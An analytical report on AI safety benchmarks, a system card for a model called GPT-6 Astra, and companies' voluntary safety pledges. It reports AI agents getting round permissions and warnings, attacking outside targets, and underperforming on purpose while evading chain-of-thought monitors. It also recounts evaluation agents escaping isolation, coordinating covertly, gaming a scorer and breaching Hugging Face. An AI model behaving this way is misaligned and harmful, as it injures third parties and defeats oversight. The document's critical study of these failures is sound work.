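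The pattern is less clear for agents. Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, had a correlation of 76% with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 16%. Whether a benchmark appears to track general capability can therefore depend on which score researchers calculate from the same answers.

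F1 has a worse flaw. It combines two numbers, the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it a score of

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower than this, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A company could score higher than those five with a program that doesn't read the records.

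Another of the four, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the best safety score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so an incompetent model can appear cautious. This is the reverse of the problem with TruthfulQA, because a company could lower its model's safety score by making the model more capable.

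Wang and colleagues also found that these correlations depend heavily on the choice of models. The correlation between MMLU and correctly recognising harmless records was 85% with their first nine models but 16% with 20. R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to involve a trade-off with seven models (−64%), which vanished with 18 (2%). Nobody was trying to manipulate these figures, but a company could deliberately choose models that produce the correlation it wants. The study is also limited because Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

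More capable models did worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −44% between general knowledge and good behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, describes similar early evidence from several other tests. It also reports that agents sometimes identify an action as unsafe and carry it out anyway, which supports the 2024 distinction between knowing what is right and doing it. A company can't safety-wash with such tests by scaling up its models, though it can still leave them out of its announcement.

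### Whether the tests measure anything at all

A benchmark can be flawed even if its scores don't correlate with general capability. It may lack construct validity, which means that it doesn't measure the quality it is supposed to measure. A test can give consistent results and still have this problem, just as a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning but can't measure height.

Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half either used a contested definition of what they measured or didn't define it, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A company that quotes a two-point gain without a margin of error hasn't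 shown that anything changed. Still, a test whose creators never checked it may work, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in concluding that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

Combining several safety tests can make the result harder to interpret. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one number, which people commonly read as a model's safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines one of the five, HarmBench, and begins with the question of whether a general tendency to refuse harmful requests exists. A model might refuse every question about explosives but readily write a fraudulent email. If so, its average refusal rate would not measure a single tendency, and two models with the same rate could be dangerous in different ways.

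Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same format were more likely to agree than two meant to measure the same quality. They compared three formats: multiple choice, written answers that a program checks against a key, and written answers that another AI model grades. When they grouped the tests only by whether an AI graded them, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement at all. A company with good results on three AI-graded safety tests may therefore have less independent evidence than it seems.

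### What companies could report

Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's capabilities correlation, and that researchers design benchmarks for which it is low. Publishing the correlation takes little work and would have warned readers about BBQ Disambiguated. Aiming for a low correlation is riskier, because a benchmark's creators could get one by adding noise or by choosing models that produce it. Creators should also have to show that the benchmark predicts something, such as how often a model misbehaves in realistic use.

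Comparing a new model with others of similar ability would also help. Suppose a company's old model scored 60 on a truthfulness test, its new one scores 78, and other models as capable as the new one typically score 70. The company could say that its score rose by 18 points, of which about 10 would be expected from greater ability and 8 might come from its safety work. A controlled experiment is better still, such as the one in which OpenAI trained two models with equal computing power and changed only part of the training data. Ren and colleagues doubt that such comparisons will survive as a voluntary norm, because companies feel strong pressure to raise a popular score in whatever way is easiest.

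## Companies' own safety evaluations and system cards

Stronger models score higher on many safety benchmarks, which gives their makers a reason to quote the scores. On tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, companies have a reason to want low scores, because a low score is reassuring. A company can get one by using a poor test or by failing to elicit the model's full abilities.

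Companies publish these results in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model on 3 September, is detailed enough for readers to trace how the company gets from its tests to its claims.

### From a danger to a score

A company first chooses which dangers to test for. Under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that different dangerous abilities require, OpenAI assessed Astra for three: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A company can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of. OpenAI is still developing tests of whether separate agents contact each other without permission, based partly on an incident in which its agents had already done so.

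The company then designs tasks that stand in for the danger, since it can't safely ask a model to help build a real weapon. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so four of its biology tests measure whether a model can solve problems that come up in experiments. If that assumption is wrong, a model could score low and still help a novice overcome the main obstacle. Faulty tasks can also make a model look harmless. OpenAI dropped an older test of AI research ability partly because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions.

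Testers have to draw out the model's best performance. A determined attacker may have more time or better tools than they do, so if the model fails a test, that doesn't prove it lacks the ability. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

Refusals can also hide ability. One of the four biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%), well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the others fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%), so Astra passed the threshold on three of the biology tests instead of two. The correction is sensible because someone who got past the refusals might get the answers. Without it, a company could train its model to refuse more often and then report that the model had become less capable.

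### From a score to a release

A score is hard to interpret without a threshold. Thirty-six experts averaged 22.1% on a set of 322 virology questions. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly what the top fifth of those experts scored, and Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as "High" risk in biology, meaning it might help a novice create a known threat.

The next level, "Critical", covers help for an expert who wants to create a new kind of threat. OpenAI tested for this with four prediction tasks, three of them new, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. In a task about how viruses enter cells, for example, the threshold was 0.75 and Astra's best score was 0.45. OpenAI based the thresholds for the new tasks largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them was difficult. A slightly lower threshold wouldn't have changed the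 result, but readers can't tell whether a score anywhere near 0.75 is the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

The company then decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, although the leadership also has a commercial interest in the release. The system card only summarises the report they relied on, because some details would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders have to trust that the missing parts support the decision.

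### Whether the reports support their conclusions

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, reviewed evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims. Models often did well on tests of biology and hacking, and the companies usually didn't explain why such results showed that the models were safe. He also thought the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to tell how serious the failure was.

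STREAM, a reporting standard published the same year, addresses this kind of complaint for chemical and biological tests. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It asks a company to report which threat a test relates to, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how well people do on the same questions, and how the results led to the company's conclusion. A company could follow the standard and still use a weak test, but readers would be more likely to notice.

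The Astra card addresses Stein-Perlman's main complaint fairly well for the lower biology threshold, because readers can compare Astra's scores with those of experts and see how refusals changed Astra's scores. It does less well for the higher threshold. Readers learn that Astra scored below a cutoff, but have little information for judging whether the cutoff is set at the right level.

### Astra's workplace tests

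OpenAI also tested whether Astra misbehaves. In one set of tests, the model did office work in realistic email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated so that mistakes were easy, but every task had a safe solution. Astra produced a misaligned outcome, such as a purchase the user hadn't authorised, 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

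Those figures come from a setting that customers don't normally use. By default, OpenAI gives the model a confirmation policy, which tells it when to stop and ask for the user's approval. OpenAI reported both settings in the same table:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
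| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

(Some rates for single outcomes are higher than the overall rate, presumably because they cover only the tasks that tested for that outcome.)

The overall rate fell by 82% without the policy and by 63% with it. The 82% drop is a better measure of what OpenAI's training achieved, but the 63% drop is a better measure of what customers gained, because written instructions had already cut Sol's rate by more than half. A company that advertised only the 82% figure would be telling the truth but exaggerating the benefit to customers. Neither figure measures how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes.

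Other tests also favoured Astra. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. When a warning or a refused permission blocked an office task, Sol tried to get round it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but Astra still tried to get round about one in five of these obstacles. "Better aligned than Sol" therefore describes it much better than "aligned".

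Outside testers saw more serious misconduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). OpenAI gives no figures for Sol on this test, so the result doesn't show which of the two models is better aligned.

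Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo test, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates weren't substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed this awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had little time for testing. The same doubt applies to AISI's bad result, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real companies.

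### Reasoning that reveals less

Before a model like Astra answers, it writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought. OpenAI uses other AI models to read it and look for signs of misconduct. This works only if the chain of thought reveals what the model is doing, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's.

Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, and sometimes writes almost none. It can also control the text of its reasoning much better. Researchers told each model to follow odd rules in its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Although nobody had told Astra to hide its attacks, it then wrote less, and the monitor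 caught fewer of them.

This weakness also affects capability tests. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge without being detected. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this secretly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide deliberate errors but gives little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. Still, OpenAI can now be less sure that a low score on a dangerous-capability test means low ability.

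It also bears on the claim that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor flag serious misconduct. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a fall of 53%. But it judged misconduct by reading the models' reasoning, so part of the fall could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. For this to explain the whole fall, the share of misconduct the monitor catches would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting data, and OpenAI found that monitors which also saw a model's actions were much better at catching sabotage. It is more plausible for subtler misconduct.

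OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points. The third is that Astra is "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", and the fifth is that the model has become harder to monitor. OpenAI also explains there that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and that researchers need ways of checking alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. A company that only wanted a good headline would probably have left the monitoring problems in the long document instead of giving them their own point in the overview.

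Even so, the overview presents them as separate findings, when the second is a reason to be less confident in the first. OpenAI even cites the alignment tests as grounds for releasing a model that is harder to monitor. The system card's version of the third point ends with a sentence directing readers to the limits of the tests, including Astra's awareness of being evaluated, but the overview omits that sentence. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI also expanded the card's warnings to explain that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

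OpenAI's advertising was less careful than its safety overview, which is mostly candid. According to the AI publication Transformer, the company called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", while one of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, said he was "deeply worried" about the decline in monitorability. The slogan is safety-washing in the everyday sense, because beating an earlier OpenAI model in OpenAI's tests doesn't show that Astra is more aligned than every other company's models.

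### The evaluation that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's safety evaluations caused the kind of harm it was meant to measure. The company was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

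Agents had already got round both restrictions during training in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left each other messages in a shared system for installing software. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the evaluations.

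By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead.

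Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Faults in the test helped cause the attack. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that agents looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, but wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn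 how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on attempts to look up solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack gained the agents nothing. An agent could therefore have received credit for an exploit it never built, which would have led OpenAI to overestimate its ability.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several earlier signs and failed to act on them. In one heading of its technical report, OpenAI wrote that evaluations like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", and in a later heading it described how agents moved beyond that environment. The first heading may refer to the environment's design, but it is a poor description of what happened.

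METR's investigation was only partly independent of OpenAI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that, apart from cases it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators also acknowledged that they made some drafting choices out of worry that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

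The larger gap is that METR's scope excluded the events in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The independent report explains the agents' behaviour well, but the public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why it missed the early signs.

OpenAI's test was dangerous because it was demanding and the models were highly capable. None of this suggests that the evaluation was for show, but a company that can't contain the model it is testing can't count the test purely as a gain in safety.

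### Unwelcome findings

The best defence of company evaluations is that they have produced results the companies would rather not have had. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, its first model at that level, even though Irregular, an outside security firm, had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and exploited them with almost no human help. The company based its rating on the more worrying evidence and accepted the burden of extra safeguards. A "Critical" rating also advertises a model's skill, so the decision wasn't entirely against OpenAI's interests, but the company could have cited Irregular's result and chosen the lower rating. It also shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests.

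Access before release also let outsiders find problems. AISI discovered the simulated attacks, and OpenAI published that finding in its system card. AISI also found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. This matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write. AISI also noticed that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that users receive were missing during long simulated hacking runs, which could make it harder for outsiders to monitor the model.

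OpenAI published all this bad news itself, which is hard to explain if every system card is just public relations. But bad news in a card doesn't show that the company included all of it, or that the testers had time to find it. Apollo had three days with Astra. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model evades them in practice, and OpenAI released Astra without waiting for an answer.

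## Voluntary commitments and how far companies kept them

No British law required OpenAI to let AISI test Astra, or to wait for AISI to finish. AI companies do much of their safety work under voluntary commitments, which they can make, reword or drop as they like. A company gets good publicity when it makes a pledge, but the public learns only later, if at all, whether the company kept it.

### What makes a pledge checkable

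A restaurant's promise to "take hygiene seriously" is too vague for anyone to show that it was broken. If the restaurant instead promises that the city's health inspector will visit by 1 March, and that it will close if she finds rats, anyone can find out by 2 March whether it kept its promise, because the pledge specifies an act, a date, a judge and a consequence.

Political theorists use a similar standard. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adopts three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe what someone does, a competent body can make them justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

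Companies have made three prominent sets of pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed a year later. Some commitments name a specific action, such as having outsiders red-team a model or rewarding people who report flaws. Others are so vague that a company could hardly break them. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

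The first version also covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In May 2024 sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on what safeguards different dangerous capabilities require, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

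The third set is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a 308-word text signed by President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026).

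| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite act | In some items, such as rewards for reporting flaws | Publish a safety framework | Work with an outside auditor; appoint a board committee |
| Date | No deadline | February 2025 | None in the text |
| Named judge | None | None | An auditor and a committee that each company chooses |
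| Consequence for breaking it | None | None | None |

The White House has since added dates to the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by that date. Journalists can now check whether each company has hired an auditor, but not whether its controls are good, because each company sets its own minimum. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method.

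Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the accord lacks the 2023 pledges' specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. She is right that the pledges were more detailed, but the accord improves on them by giving someone outside the company the job of checking its controls.

The most testable promise in the accord is that companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A single break-in by a model after the signing would show that its company had broken the promise. But the public would know this only if it heard about the break-in, and none of the four layers requires a company to report one.

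That October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the White House responded that notification was "not optional". It didn't directly answer questions about how it would monitor whether companies kept the accord.

### How companies scored on the 2023 pledges

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the 2023 pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the pledges' own words, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each item by the end of 2024. They accepted only evidence the companies had published themselves. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and the whole team settled disagreements.

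The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 items (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had much less time than the others, came last with four items (13%).

The companies did best on the commitment to mark AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no models that produce images or audio, and they got the full four points because they had nothing to label. A company that scored 11 out of 30 (37%) this way would have scored 7 out of 26 (27%) if the researchers had left out the items on labelling. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment.

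The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%.) Companies have good reason to keep security details private, and some signatories largely don't develop models. However, at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three security items, so companies could safely disclose some details.

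Scores also varied by item. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for testing for all the risks named in the pledges. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, so OpenAI did not get that point despite having the highest overall score. No company passed the item on helping citizens understand the technology.

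The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents abuse material from being detected. But a company that had kept a promise privately got no credit for it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so the scores are better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did. Wang and colleagues openly favour more disclosure, and two of them had helped create an index that grades AI companies on transparency.

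The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. Two people who ignored the evidence and each answered "yes" 53% of the time would agree on about half. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges. If two researchers with the same documents often disagree about whether a company kept a pledge, the company can probably claim that it did.

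### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is easier to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one. That left eight of the twenty signatories, including the French developer Mistral AI, without one months after the deadline. No government penalised them. xAI published only a draft by the deadline, promised a revised version within three months, and then missed that second deadline.

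Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, also graded the twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Many of the marks were low because the frameworks commit companies to little that anyone could check. Companies promised to keep risks "acceptable" without defining the word in measurable terms, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. For serious steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measured risk against what competitors were doing, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

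Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. They accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, and one could object that a young industry shouldn't have to match nuclear power. But a company would struggle to argue that a safeguard is impractical when a competitor has already committed to it.

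The choice of criteria still matters. SaferAI rated the companies against a standard that its own staff had helped write, and three people co-wrote both the standard and the ratings. The ratings also cover only the companies' written frameworks, and a company might be more careful in practice than its framework requires, or might ignore it.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers a company's safety practices more broadly. No company got above a C+ in the July 2026 edition, according to WBUR. The institute itself campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its advocacy doesn't make its grades wrong, but someone who thinks the danger is smaller might have graded the same conduct more generously.

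These ratings can't establish how good the companies are, because each uses a different standard. Cohere, for example, scored 43% on the White House pledges and 8% for its framework. A company could truthfully quote whichever score looked better. It is more informative to compare companies on the same test, or to compare one company's current promises with its past ones. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

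### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained perhaps the strongest pledge any of these companies had made. From September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put in place the safeguards the policy required. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

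Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time magazine by saying that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and everyone may end up less safe. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but governments had mostly put economic growth first. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

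Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so it could have made the same argument against pausing alone then. The old policy was supposed to provide clear moments that would set off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of the new policy, welcomed its emphasis on reporting but told Time he worried that danger could rise gradually, with no such moment.

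The new condition is also weaker than it looks. If every company promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, the promise could bind at most one company at a time, and none in a close race. OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

In Anthropic's defence, it would have been worse to keep advertising a pledge it no longer meant to honour, and that would have been safety-washing. Announcing a weaker promise at least lets people adjust their trust. But some people may have joined the company, invested in it or argued against regulation partly because of the old pledge, and they can't undo what they did in those years. A company can still pause when it chooses, as OpenAI did several times in 2026, but outsiders can no longer tell from Anthropic's policy when it would have to pause.

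### Whether pledges change what companies do

Defenders of pledges need to show that companies behaved differently because of them. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies that first signed the White House pledges what they had done in the first year, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. She also doubted that the pledges had caused the progress, since the companies might have done the same things anyway.

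Wang and colleagues' scores don't resolve this doubt. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. The July signers had slightly more time, but both groups had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the July signers' practices were already closer to the pledges, which would mean that the White House mostly got promises from companies that were already keeping them.

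There is better evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect. Before the summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks. In the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 published theirs, and xAI published a draft. The five companies would be very unlikely to have chosen the same ten days without the pledge. But publishing a document takes little effort, and SaferAI's grades suggest that many of the frameworks committed the companies to little.

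Pledges also give employees and journalists something to hold a company to. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team working on controlling superhuman AI. Ten months later, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the team had never received anything close to that share. These people could point to a missed promise because OpenAI had named a number. But OpenAI hadn't set a yearly schedule, so while the team existed, the company could have said that it would catch up.

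In 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests. Google had published a report some weeks after the release and replied that it was keeping its commitments. The politicians couldn't enforce the pledge, but without it they would first have had to argue that Google had a duty to publish early.

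Courts might one day make a similar argument. The law firm Arnold & Porter told clients in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that commitments like the accord can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. If most developers hire outside auditors, a developer that refuses will find it harder to say that nobody does.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, pledged to assess their models for safety before release and keep testing them afterwards. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that DeepSeek is said to have tested its models for hacking and self-replication abilities, but that it did not publish the tests. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether or how well DeepSeek kept its pledge.

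### Pledges as a substitute for law

Critics' most serious worry is that pledges delay binding rules. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Politicians who believe the pledge may then see less need for a law. The 2023 signatories said they intended to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

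Some politicians prefer pledges to laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the incidents of 2026 by calling for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress introduced bills. After signing the accord, Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". These responses don't prove that Congress would have passed a law if the companies had promised nothing, since Trump opposed regulation before the accord existed. He revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, but the 2023 pledges remained in place, which is an argument for having both pledges and government rules.

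Pledges can also become the basis for laws. Companies invented frontier safety frameworks, and most of those that published one did so because of a voluntary summit pledge. Zhang and colleagues describe how the EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York then adopted the idea, and they recommend that China require frameworks too. Legislators don't have to prove that a rule is feasible if several companies already claim to follow it. The accord's signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

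A law that holds companies to their own promises can reward vague ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to "consider appropriate measures" almost certainly can't break that promise, so it is less likely to be fined than one that promises to pause at a stated level of risk. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying what a framework must contain. Under the EU's code, for instance, a company must define risk tiers by measurable abilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached.

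## Training pauses and withheld releases as evidence of intent

Pausing training immediately delays a company's work and costs it money, while making a pledge costs it little at first. OpenAI told reporters that its summer pause was evidence that it was "pacing model development". The pause is also evidence of sincerity only if a company that didn't care about safety would have been less likely to pause in the same position.

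A restaurant that closes for a week after an inspector finds rats loses a week's takings, but even an owner who cares nothing for hygiene would close, because the inspector would make him. If he finds the rats himself and closes before anyone else knows, he loses the same amount and we learn much more about him. Bayes' rule expresses the difference:

odds after the act = odds before × P(act | company cares) / P(act | company doesn't care)

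As an example with invented numbers, suppose you think a company is equally likely to care about safety or not. If a caring company would pause 80% of the time and an indifferent one 20%, a pause multiplies the odds that the company cares by 4, raising your estimate from 50% to 80%. If a public scandal raises those rates to 95% and 76%, a pause raises your estimate only to 56%. Two pauses that each multiply the odds by 4 would raise it to 94%, but only if the same scandal didn't cause both.

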